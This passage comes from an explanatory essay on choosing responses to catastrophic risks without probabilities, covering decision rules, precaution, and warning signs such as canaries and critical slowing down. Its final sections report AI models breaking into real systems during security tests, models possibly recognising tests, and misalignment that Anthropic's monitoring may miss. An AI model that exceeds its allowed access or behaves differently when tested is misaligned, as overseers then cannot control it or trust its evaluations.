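Smith prefers to refine the normic account, which needs only an order. In the original version, an event is maximally risky if it happens in at least one of the most normal worlds, so a coin landing heads and the same coin landing tails are both maximally risky. He now arranges worlds in nested spheres, with the most normal in the smallest sphere. An event's score is the number of spheres where it happens in every world minus the number where it happens in none. Heads and tails both score 0, as does the lottery bomb, while the bomb that depends on the Queen speaking Polish has a negative score. A positive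 score means that the event's absence would need explaining. Another influenza pandemic in the next hundred years would probably have a positive score, because a century without one would be surprising. The refined version separates some dangers that the original ranks as equally and maximally risky, but small risks still don't add up to a large one.

### What an institution may rely on

*The Epistemic Risk of Risk* sorts claims about risk by their standing within an institution. The highest is assurance-grade knowledge (K), which a board can certify or a regulator can rely on. Below it is a working commitment (B), which can justify monitoring, stress tests or precautions while the evidence is incomplete. A claim may also be merely live, meaning the institution hasn't ruled it out. A coastal authority could treat sea-level rise above 2 metres as live, and later make it a working commitment,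 without assigning it a probability. The paper still keeps probability for estimating the likelihood and size of losses.

In a graded version, the institution's support for a claim and the degree to which the claim remains live both run from 0 to 1. With a standard choice of operations, these are the same as N and Π in possibility theory, so the planners' figures would give a support of 0.6 for a rise below 2 metres and leave a rise above 2 metres live to degree 0.4. The paper also defines a "hesitation margin", the gap between the degree to which a claim remains live and the institution's support for it. If the support for a claim is 0.4 and the support for its denial is 0.2, the claim is live to degree 0.8 and the margin is 0.4. The margin plays much the same role as the gap between belief and plausibility. Somebody still has to supply the degrees.

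The framework is more original in its treatment of risks that an institution has missed. Suppose a dam is unsafe but the regulator doesn't know it. This gap in its knowledge is itself a danger, so it seems the regulator ought to be able to discover it. But if the regulator knew that "the dam is unsafe and we don't know it", it would know that the dam is unsafe. Then "we don't know it" would be false, and nobody can know something false. So if every real risk were knowable, including every gap of this kind, there could be no such gaps, and the regulator would already know every real risk.

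*The Epistemic Risk of Risk* avoids this absurd result by assigning the gaps to a separate audit layer. An outside auditor can know without contradiction that the dam is unsafe and that the regulator doesn't know it, though the auditor may have gaps of its own.

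## How can one choose what to do without probabilities?

A government cannot decide what to do about dangers from a ranking alone, because the ranking leaves out what each response would cost and how much harm would remain if things went badly. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without probabilities, which start from a list of scenarios and the losses in each. The choice a rule leads to depends heavily on which scenarios are listed.

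### Worst cases and regrets

Suppose a laboratory alters dangerous viruses to learn how to make better vaccines, and a government worries about a leak. The government can do nothing, prepare by tightening containment and storing protective equipment, or halt the research and lose its benefits. The table shows invented losses for each option if there is no leak, if a leak causes a local outbreak (moderate), and if a leak causes a pandemic (catastrophe).

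| | No hazard | Moderate | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Prepare | 10 | 15 | 300 |
| Halt the research | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst losses are 1,000 for doing nothing, 300 for preparing and 60 for halting, so the government halts the research. In a chapter of Knuuttila and colleagues' *Modeling the Possible*, the philosopher Joe Roussos (2025) uses a rule of this kind to show that a set of possibilities with no ranking among them is enough to support a decision.

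Another rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a scenario is its loss minus the smallest loss possible under any option in that scenario. In a pandemic, halting would have been best, so preparing has a regret of 300 − 60 = 240. The largest regrets are 940 for doing nothing, 240 for preparing and 60 for halting, so the government again halts the research.

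Now suppose someone points out that a natural virus might cause a pandemic, and that the laboratory's research would produce the vaccine in time. In this fourth scenario, the losses are 0 for doing nothing, 10 for preparing and 1,200 for halting. Halting now has a worst loss and a largest regret of 1,200, so preparing is the best option under both rules, even though nobody has learned anything new about leaks.

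Removing a scenario can matter as much. If the government decides that a leaked virus could not spread around the world, and removes the catastrophe from the original table, both rules again choose preparation. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson for the general point that a decision depends as much on where one draws the line between possible and impossible as on which rule one chooses.

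Maximin and least regret can also disagree. Suppose better equipment cut a prepared government's loss from a pandemic to 61. Under maximin, the government would still halt the research, because its worst loss would be 60 instead of 61. It would lose 50 more in the harmless case to save 1 in the disastrous one. Under least regret, it would switch to preparation, because its largest regret would then be 10.

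But the least-regret rule also has an odd weakness, because adding an option the government would never take can change its choice between two others. Suppose a minister proposes doubling the research, which would bring a gain of 300 if there is no hazard, a loss of 100 in a local outbreak and a loss of 2,000 in a pandemic. Under the rule this is the worst option. Yet the missed gain raises the largest regret to 360 for halting and 310 for preparing, so the government now prepares instead of halting.

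In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that the rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. If the government gives the best case a weight of 0.9, preparing scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 300 = 39, halting scores 60 and doing nothing scores 100, so it prepares, the option with the lowest score. With any weight below about 0.83, it would halt the research. The rule ignores everything between the extremes, so the loss from doing nothing in a local outbreak could rise from 40 to 900 without changing any score.

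### Good enough in most futures

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend deciding what outcome would be good enough, then looking for the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. They call this robust satisficing. In the table with four scenarios, if the government will tolerate a loss of up to 300, preparing is good enough in all four scenarios and the other options in only three. If it will tolerate a loss of no more than 100, each option is good enough in three scenarios, so the rule ranks them equally.

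The best-known method built on this idea is robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND around 2000. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says it aims to improve decisions instead of predictions. A computer can generate thousands of scenarios, while traditional scenario planners may write only two or three. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, explain the method through an early study by Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should subsidise energy-efficient technology as well as taxing carbon.

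1. They built a model in which a varied population of energy users makes decisions that affect the economy and, through it, later decisions.
2. They chose three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
3. They set plausible ranges for the quantities they were unsure of, and a search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations of values to stand in for all the rest.
4. They varied the five quantities that mattered most to the decision, held the others at their averages, and calculated each policy's regret in every resulting scenario.
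5. The last step is to search the full range of combinations for cases where the favoured policy fails, and to revise the policies or the scenarios if there are any.

The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if energy users differed in their preferences and either the new technologies became cheaper with scale or people learned about them by using them. Robalino and Lempert also worked out which probabilities would favour each policy. The combined policy did better when severe climate damage and these departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately probable. The method can therefore use probabilities, but analysts work out which ones would change the decision before anyone has to estimate them.

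Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to voting to explain why to look for policies that are good enough in many futures rather than best in many futures. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a tax combined with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot offers two combined policies that differ only in the size of the subsidy, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins. Letting people vote for every policy they find acceptable usually prevents this. Likewise, two similar plans for preparing for a leak could split the futures in which preparation is best, and both could lose to a plan that is best in fewer futures than preparation as a whole.

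There is little direct evidence that robust decision making leads to better long-term results, because those results are decades away. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that experience can settle the matter soon, since people with good evidence about which ways of deciding work over such periods would not be so deeply uncertain. Researchers who use the method also claim less for it than its name suggests. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider, and does not determine the best strategy.

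### Matching the rule to the uncertainty

Stefánsson argues in *Catastrophic Risk* that the right rule for responding to a catastrophic risk may depend on how much people know about the probabilities. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact with good confidence, so a government can choose the option with the best expected value, as standard decision theory recommends.

Stefánsson thinks people know something weaker about a climate catastrophe, such as that it is at least as probable as drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of ten. They may then be able to use a range of probabilities. Suppose the government knows only that the chance of a pandemic from the laboratory is between 10% and 20%, and that otherwise there is no hazard. The expected loss from preparing is then between 39 and 68, while the loss from halting is always 60. A rule that compares the worst expected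 losses favours halting the research. If the range were 5% to 15%, the same rule would favour preparing, with an expected loss of at most 53.5. Plain maximin would favour halting either way, because it ignores the range.

The choice under this rule still depends entirely on the most pessimistic probability. Stefánsson suggests that the rule may be too cautious and mentions a version that also gives weight to the best expected result. With equal weights and a range of 10% to 20%, preparing scores 53.5, which is higher than halting. Mogensen and Thorstad describe another approach, which the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed in 1966 and which helped inspire robust decision making. It selects the option that is best for the largest share of the probabilities. Preparing is best up to about 17%, or nearly three quarters of the range, so this approach also selects preparing.

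Stefánsson places extinction by AI among the catastrophes that people are merely aware of. Experts will give a probability, but he thinks they would readily admit that it is only a guess, and he doubts that it is wise to base decisions on it. In such cases a government might use maximin, postpone the decision or choose something it can change later. The classification may be too strict. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates of the superforecasters and the specialists for AI differed by a factor of about eight, but both were far above the usual estimates for asteroids. If even that comparison is reliable, people know more about extinction by AI than that it is possible.

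The worst position is not to have thought of the catastrophe at all. Someone who doesn't suspect that their list of possibilities is incomplete cannot be asked to choose differently. Stefánsson finds no consensus on how someone who does suspect this should choose.

As Roussos says, a description of uncertainty should contain as much information as the evidence justifies, and no more. A more detailed description allows finer decisions. This principle is a problem for possibilists who want to rank possibilities, because much of their case rests on an argument by the climate scientist David Stainforth and colleagues that nobody can justify giving some climate models more weight than others. Ranking the models' results seems to require such weights. Roussos does not think the problem is insoluble, but he asks possibilists to show how much of a ranking the models can support. Katzav leaves decision-making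 aside in his own defence of possibilism and refers readers to Roussos's treatment, which he describes as sympathetic.

Maximin has a related difficulty, because the worst case in a set of models may not be the worst that could happen. Stainforth and colleagues examined models that gave changes in average Mediterranean rainfall from −28% to +20%, and they expected further research to widen such ranges. A water company that prepared for a fall of 28% could therefore face a larger one.

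### Do these rules hide a probability?

Critics of these rules say that they only appear to do without probabilities. Take the original table and suppose that only "no hazard" and "catastrophe" can happen, with a probability p of catastrophe. The expected loss from preparing is

10(1 − p) + 300p = 10 + 290p,

and halting costs 60. The two are equal when p = 50/290, or about 17%. A government that prefers halting to preparing therefore acts as if the catastrophe had a chance above 17%. If the chance were really 1%, preparing would have an expected loss of 12.9, and the government would be paying more than four times as much to halt the research.

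The least-regret rule comes even closer to using a definite probability. When there are only two options and two scenarios, and each option is better in a different scenario, the rule always picks the option that would have the lower expected loss if the scenarios were equally probable.

Mogensen and Thorstad raise the same objection against robust satisficing. Saying that one option is good enough in more scenarios than another requires counting the scenarios, and counting them equally is much like treating them as equally probable. In the table with four scenarios and a tolerable loss of 100, the options tied. If an analyst splits the catastrophe into a leak in summer and a leak in winter, with the same losses in each, halting is good enough in four scenarios out of five and ranks first. If the analyst splits the natural pandemic instead, halting comes last.

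They consider a reply for the version that counts probability distributions instead of scenarios. Perhaps no single distribution is correct, and the evidence supports the whole set. A count over the set would then not be a probability, because it would not measure how likely each distribution is to be true. But this reply doesn't help with the more common practice of counting scenarios, because exactly one scenario will come true.

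Possibilists can answer that acting as if something were probable is different from believing it. The choice to halt the research fits every probability from 17% to 100%, so one can't infer a single probability from it. The threshold also moves when the hazard stays the same. With the better equipment that cuts the loss from a pandemic to 61, maximin still halts the research, but the choice now fits only probabilities above 98%, though the equipment can hardly have changed the government's opinion of the viruses. Katzav adds, about climate models, that people should replace or improve an unreliable method that informs important policy, even if it is the best they have. On this view, people shouldn't rely on a bad estimate just because they lack a better one.

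This answers the charge that the rules contain a secret belief, but it does not answer the director of the laboratory, who can reasonably ask why the government is acting as if the chance were above 17% when nobody has shown that it is. The possibilist can ask why the government should act as if it were below 17%, which nobody has shown either. The calculation is still useful to both of them, because they only need to agree on whether the probability is above or below 17%. Experts who would refuse to say "6%" may be willing to say "less than one in six".

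### Precaution and far-fetched scenarios

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that people should take special care when science is uncertain and their actions could cause a catastrophe. People disagree about what else it requires. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Betz cites, limits the use of maximin to cases where reliable probabilities are lacking, the other options have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about what they could gain beyond what maximin guarantees. In the original table, only the last condition is doubtful. Halting the research guarantees a loss of no more than 60, but a government may care a great deal about the 50 it could save by preparing instead, especially if the 60 includes patients who would have received the vaccines.

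Maximin also needs a limit on which scenarios count. According to Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that it applies only to realistic possibilities, not far-fetched ones. Without such a limit, maximin can support almost any choice. Suppose a critic of preparation adds a fifth scenario, in which a foreign government mistakes the stored equipment for a sign of biological war and attacks first, at a loss of 5,000. The other options lose nothing in this scenario. The worst losses are now 1,000 for doing nothing, 5,000 for preparing and 1,200 for halting, so maximin now favors doing nothing. Imagining two more scenarios has changed the recommendation from halting to preparing, and then to doing nothing.

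The wizard who asks for a wallet in Pascal's mugging causes trouble for expected value because the reward he promises can grow faster than its probability shrinks. Maximin is more vulnerable to threats of this kind because it ignores probabilities. If the wizard threatens a disaster, it doesn't need to be very large, only worse than every other outcome being considered.

One remedy is to ignore scenarios that fall below some minimum probability or plausibility. Regulators already ignore small risks, but Stefánsson warns that the risks they ignore one chemical at a time may add up. A plausibility test, such as requiring a known mechanism or precedent, would rule out the wizard more easily than the foreign attack, since governments have misread each other's intentions before.

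Another remedy is to look for an opposite possibility. A second wizard might punish anyone who hands over a wallet, and there is no more reason to believe in one wizard than in the other. Hansson recommends tests of this kind. Betz describes a case where one person rejects an option because it might lead to a disaster, and another replies that the alternative might lead to an equally terrible one. Betz considers both arguments weak and preliminary because each mentions only some of the possible effects, but thinks they may help people build a better argument piece by piece.

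Opposed possibilities cancel only if they are about equally bad and equally well supported. The two wizards plausibly meet both conditions. The leak and the natural pandemic do not, because both laboratory leaks of viruses and natural pandemics have happened, and the evidence about how often each happens is different. Saying that one outweighs the other means comparing how likely they are, even without numbers. Maximin can't make that comparison, because it keeps both scenarios in the table and uses only the worse one.

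### "Big bang, low bar"

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) defends the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Applying this principle takes a judgement of likelihood, but not a very precise one. Price, a philosopher who helped to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. He argues that the burden of proof should be unequal because the two possible errors are not equally harmful. Hospitals examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than doing an unnecessary examination. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

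His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather affected the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned against the launch the day before, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large statistical trials, but their rough figure was a far better guide than the official one.

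Price concludes that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever people have to choose and doing nothing is one of the options. Taken literally, this is too strong, because one can use maximin to choose from the table without any probabilities. But the choice is much harder to defend to someone who has to make sacrifices for it if one says nothing about how likely the danger is.

For AI, Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. No safety argument for a new technology could easily meet that standard, given Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments. The principle therefore works better as a reason to investigate a danger than as a reason to forbid the activity. The probability needed to justify a response depends on how burdensome the response is as well as how bad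 the catastrophe would be. In the table with two scenarios, preparing beats doing nothing once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 1.4%, while halting beats preparing only above 17%. An inquiry that involved a loss of 0.1 and allowed the government to avoid a loss of 1,000 would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 1 in 10,000.

Price accepts that tiny probabilities of huge disasters could be used to prohibit almost anything, and says that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He thinks the problem doesn't arise for AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Possibilists distrust such estimates, though even the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI is tens of thousands of times higher than one in 10 million.

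The principle also doesn't determine how to divide money among several dangers that all meet its conditions. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised this difficulty in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), a review of Richard Posner's book on catastrophes. He asked how anyone can know that society does too little about some risks and too much about others if nobody knows how big the risks are. Maximin doesn't solve this problem. Suppose two hazards could each cause human extinction and the government can afford to prevent only one. The worst case is extinction whichever hazard it prevents, and also if it keeps the money, so maximin ranks all three options equally. A refinement called leximin, which compares the next-worst outcomes when the worst are tied, implies that the government should spend the money, but doesn't determine on which hazard.

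### Keeping options open

A government may be able to decide better if it waits to learn more. Suppose it can suspend the research for a year, at a loss of 5, while scientists find out which scenario is true. It then picks the best response, so its total loss is 5 if there is no hazard, 20 in the moderate case and 65 in the catastrophe. The largest regret is 5, so the least-regret rule strongly favours the pause. Maximin rejects it in the original table, because 65 is worse than the loss of 60 from an immediate halt. Maximin compares only worst cases, so it gives no weight to the benefit of learning that the worst case won't happen. Once the natural pandemic is included among the scenarios, maximin also favours the pause.

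Stefánsson considers the objection that postponing is just another option, to be judged by the same rules as the rest. He suggests that postponing can also be seen as a decision not to draw up the table yet. That seems right when people are still unsure which scenarios and responses belong in it. In *Making Climate Decisions*, Bradley and Steele (2015) likewise treat uncertainty as arising while people frame a decision, before they apply any rule.

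If the downsides of waiting are too great, Stefánsson suggests choosing an option that is easy to change. A halt to research may be hard to reverse. If the researchers take other jobs and the laboratory closes, the government can't restart the work in the month when a natural virus appears. It might instead stop the most dangerous experiments, keep the staff on safer ones and preserve the samples. This would cost more than closing the laboratory, but the government could later resume the research or end it for good.

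Both strategies depend on learning something in time. If a year of tests cannot show whether an altered virus would spread between people, the government has paid 5 and still faces the same choice as in the original table.

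## What can serve as a warning sign?

A government that suspends dangerous research for a year has to decide what to watch in the meantime. It can start from a scenario, because some of the steps in it would leave traces before the harm begins.

### From steps to signs

The table lists what people could observe at each step of a famine that follows a large eruption, with rough times for illustration.

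| Step | Observable sign | Time before food runs short | Other scenarios with the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur reaches the upper atmosphere | Satellite measurements of sulphur and particle size | A year or more | Hardly any |
| Summers turn cold | Crop surveys | Several months | Nuclear war, asteroid impact |
| Exporters close their borders | Export bans, jumps in price | Weeks or months | Pandemic, ordinary war |
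| Less food arrives than people eat | Port and warehouse records | As long as stocks last | Any famine |

Warning signs that many scenarios share tend to come late, because different causes of famine produce the same effects only near the end. An official who watches port records will notice a shortage even if nobody had imagined its cause, but will have only until the food runs out to respond. A 30-day reserve lasts 30 days if deliveries stop completely and 300 days if they fall by a tenth. A larger reserve makes a late sign more useful by leaving more time.

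Officials also need to know whether the catastrophe could happen without a given step. If satellites find hardly any sulphur after an eruption, officials can stop worrying about cold summers, however violent the explosion looked. The absence of export bans is less reassuring, since harvests might fail so badly that exporters have nothing to sell. But necessary steps can also occur in harmless years. Many eruptions put some sulphur into the upper atmosphere without causing a famine, so officials would need to decide how much is alarming.

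### Canaries for AI

With a technology that doesn't exist yet, people may not know what the steps are. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises three signs of dangerous progress in AI that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni suggested: systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for choosing such signs.

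Researchers first pick an event, such as a particular breakthrough, and consult experts from several fields. These should include developmental psychologists and specialists in animal cognition, who know the order in which mental abilities tend to develop. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking experts directly what will lead to the event, because few have that expertise. Machine learning researchers can instead describe the limitations of the methods they use every day, and psychologists can say which human abilities machines lack. The organisers turn each limitation into a milestone. Ideally, they start with interviews and then use a larger survey to check which milestones are widely accepted.

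The experts then connect the milestones in a causal map. An arrow from A to B means, at a minimum, that progress on A allows further progress on B. Experts can draw separate maps and merge them through discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree. The canaries are the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks on the way to something important.

To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone applied it to "high-level machine intelligence", which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive measures required for economically relevant tasks. They took their milestones from Cremer's earlier interviews with 25 experts, and picked out three canaries:

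- **Representations that allow variable binding and disentanglement.** The system can separate the components of what it observes and attach reusable symbols to them. Cremer and Whittlestone thought this underpins grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- **Flexible memory.** The system can store knowledge, retrieve it in new situations and revise it. On the map, arrows lead from here to five other abilities, including continual learning and analogical reasoning.
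- **Positing unobservables.** The system can use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

Cremer and Whittlestone drew this map themselves, without the group of experts their method calls for, and they describe it as far from definitive. They also warn that such a map could speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on.

### How the 2021 list has fared

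The list has no dates, so nobody can score it like an ordinary forecast. But it implies that the canaries come first, then the abilities that depend on them, and then high-level machine intelligence. The judgements in the table are rough, because the definitions include no tests.

| Milestone | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grammar, reading comprehension | Passed |
| Mathematical reasoning | Passed; AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had left open |
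| Analogical reasoning, concept formation | Passed by most behavioural tests |
| Positing unobservables (canary) | Passed by most behavioural tests |
| Variable binding and disentanglement (canary) | Passed in behaviour; harder to establish for the internal representations |
| Flexible memory (canary) | Partly passed; systems store and search notes, but their networks mostly stay fixed after training |
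| Continual learning | Not passed, if it means that the network itself keeps learning |
| Interpretability (people can understand and manipulate a network's internal workings) | Not passed, despite progress |
| Conscious perception | No agreed test |

Analogical reasoning was supposed to depend on flexible memory, yet it appeared in systems whose networks don't change as they work. Either it doesn't depend on flexible memory, or searching through notes and long documents counts as flexible memory. The definition allows both readings, so people can still disagree about whether flexible memory has arrived, which makes it a poor warning sign.

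High-level machine intelligence has arguably arrived, at least for work done on a computer. If so, one of its three canaries was still in dispute when it arrived. The method assumes that abilities arrive in sequence, as in child development, but many of the listed abilities improved together as companies trained larger models on more data. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that a canary gives useful warning only if the next milestones come after a delay, and that this delay might sometimes be very short.

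Other forecasts from 2021 were also too slow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest in which professional forecasters badly underestimated progress on two AI benchmarks, and experts underestimated it even more. So a correct map of the milestones would not have been enough, because its readers would probably have expected too much time between them.

More recent suggestions are easier to check than flexible memory, but these signs would appear closer to the event and leave less time to prepare. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked AI researchers what would considerably change their minds about whether AI could take over AI research. Coding ability came up most often. One participant would look for 10,000 lines of code without an error, and several cited the length of the tasks that AI can complete, a measure developed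 by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Another would look for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Two participants mentioned companies keeping their best models for internal use, which would also make the other signs harder for outsiders to see.

### Slowing down before a tipping point

Some physical systems may give a warning that doesn't require a list of steps. A lake, for example, can absorb pollution for years and then abruptly turn from clear to murky. Before the change, it may take longer and longer to recover from small disturbances such as storms. Scientists call this critical slowing down.

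Let x(t) be the distance of some quantity, such as the amount of algae, from its normal level at time t. A simple model is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise,

where a, between 0 and 1, is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. If a is 0.5, only 3% of a disturbance remains after five steps, but if a is 0.9, 59% remains. Because the noise is independent of x(t), the variance at each step is a² times the previous variance plus σ², the variance of the noise. Once the variance has settled, it is the same at every step, so

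Var(x) = a²·Var(x) + σ², which gives Var(x) = σ²/(1 − a²).

The variance is 1.33σ² at a = 0.5 and 5.26σ² at a = 0.9, and it grows without limit as a approaches 1. The correlation between successive measurements, which equals a in this model, also rises. Scientists can therefore look for both changes in a long record without knowing where the tipping point is.

The warning depends on a gradual loss of stability. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) distinguishes this from two other kinds of tipping, in which a single large shock pushes a stable system into a different state, or conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. In both cases, the system may not slow down beforehand. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, conclude that abrupt shifts sometimes occur without slowing down and that systems sometimes slow down when no abrupt shift follows.

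Variance can also rise for a harmless reason. If storms become twice as strong, σ² becomes four times as large, and the variance at a = 0.5 rises to 5.33 times the original σ², almost the same as if a had risen to 0.9. The correlation would stay at 0.5, so scientists should check both measures. But *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes systems in which both measures fall before a shift, because the range of conditions from which the system can recover shrinks while its recovery within that range gets faster.

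The signs may also come too late. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting variables, they may emerge only very close to the tipping point. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports experiments on a heated device that can start producing sustained sound, in which the warning time shortened as conditions changed faster. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) finds cases where one system can tip another but only the first gives a warning, although the second may be the one that matters to a planner worried about a cascade.

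Testing a warning sign on past collapses can make it look more reliable than it is. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) simulated stable systems and selected those that had collapsed by chance. These could show the same statistical patterns as systems approaching a tipping point. A researcher who studies only collapses may therefore find the sign before many of them and wrongly infer that a system with the sign is likely to collapse.

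Detection is difficult even under favourable conditions. In a simulation in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), detecting 90% of approaching transitions meant accepting a false alarm rate of about 50%. Field results are mixed at best. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the method failed to give beekeepers useful notice of colony collapse, and cites earlier work on false alarms about abrupt sea-ice loss and on the method's limited use for lakes.

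This method is even less suited to AI development. AI capabilities keep rising instead of returning to a normal level, so there is no obvious recovery time to measure.

### Missed alarms, false alarms and ignored alarms

A lower threshold for a warning sign misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. Cremer and Whittlestone would set a low threshold, because monitoring a false canary wastes some effort while missing a real one could be much worse. How low it should be depends on the response it triggers. With the invented losses for the virus laboratory, preparing unnecessarily wastes 10 and preparing before a catastrophe saves 700, so one success would justify up to 70 false alarms. Halting the research wastes 50 if there is no hazard and saves 240 in a catastrophe, so one success would justify fewer than five. The calculation assumes that officials keep responding after the first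 few false alarms, which Currie doubts.

People can miss a warning sign because they looked in the wrong place. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic searched for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The scan had left out some tests in which the models also had internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found the omitted tests and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The same misconfiguration had exposed the models to the internet in all four cases, so the fourth was a familiar kind of danger.

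People may also see a sign and not act on it, as NASA's managers did before the *Challenger* launch. Agreeing on a threshold and a response in advance can help, but people can still argue about borderline cases. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

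Companies can also change the threshold or the promised response. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the latest version of its safety policy drops commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable when a threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing, but it also makes warnings easier to explain away. Still, companies sometimes respond to warnings. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training after a series of incidents.

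### How alarmed should anyone be?

Suppose a sign appears on 90% of the paths that lead to a pandemic from the laboratory and on 10% of those that don't. Seeing it multiplies the odds of a pandemic by nine. A person who began at even odds should now put the probability at 90%, someone who began at 1% should put it at about 8%, and someone who began at one in a million should put it at about nine in a million. The evidence is equally strong for all three, but how alarmed they should be seems to depend on a prior, which possibilists hoped to avoid using.

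Possibilists can object that the 90% and 10% are also unfounded, because nobody has a sample of paths to an unprecedented catastrophe. Counting written scenarios wouldn't help, since an analyst can change the count by splitting one scenario into two. The objection is correct, but it weakens the case for relying on the sign as much as the case for using a prior. The updating rule in possibility theory needs no prior, but it leaves the assessment of the danger unchanged if the sign is also fully possible on safe paths. A sign that appears on one safe path in ten surely meets that condition.

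Necessary steps are more helpful to possibilists. If a leaked virus can cause a pandemic only by spreading between people, and tests show that it can't spread that way, the government can rule out the scenario without assigning a prior probability. If the tests show that it can, the scenario stays on the list of possible scenarios.

A better reply is to ask which priors would change the decision. In the laboratory example with only two scenarios, halting the research was better than preparing if the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 17%. Once the sign has appeared, the prior needed to justify halting falls to about 2.3%, and preparing is better than doing nothing if the prior exceeded about 0.16%. Officials who can't agree on a prior may still agree that it was above 0.16% and start preparing. They would still be judging likelihood, but only roughly. They could also respond to a weak sign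 with cheap measures, such as more tests, and keep expensive ones for stronger signs.

### When tests find nothing

The absence of a warning sign is reassuring only to the extent that the sign would have appeared if the danger were real. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI model is dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. If a test that detects 90% of such models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones does not flag this one, the probability falls to about 1%. If the test detected only 20% of dangerous models, the same result would reduce the probability only to about 9%.

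Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice is very unlikely. It cites experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, and its own assessments. It also says the argument could fail if models recognise tests more often than the company believes, or if their abilities or tendencies change suddenly as they grow. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, describes the argument as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. That inference can be sound only if the tests are good enough.

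Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

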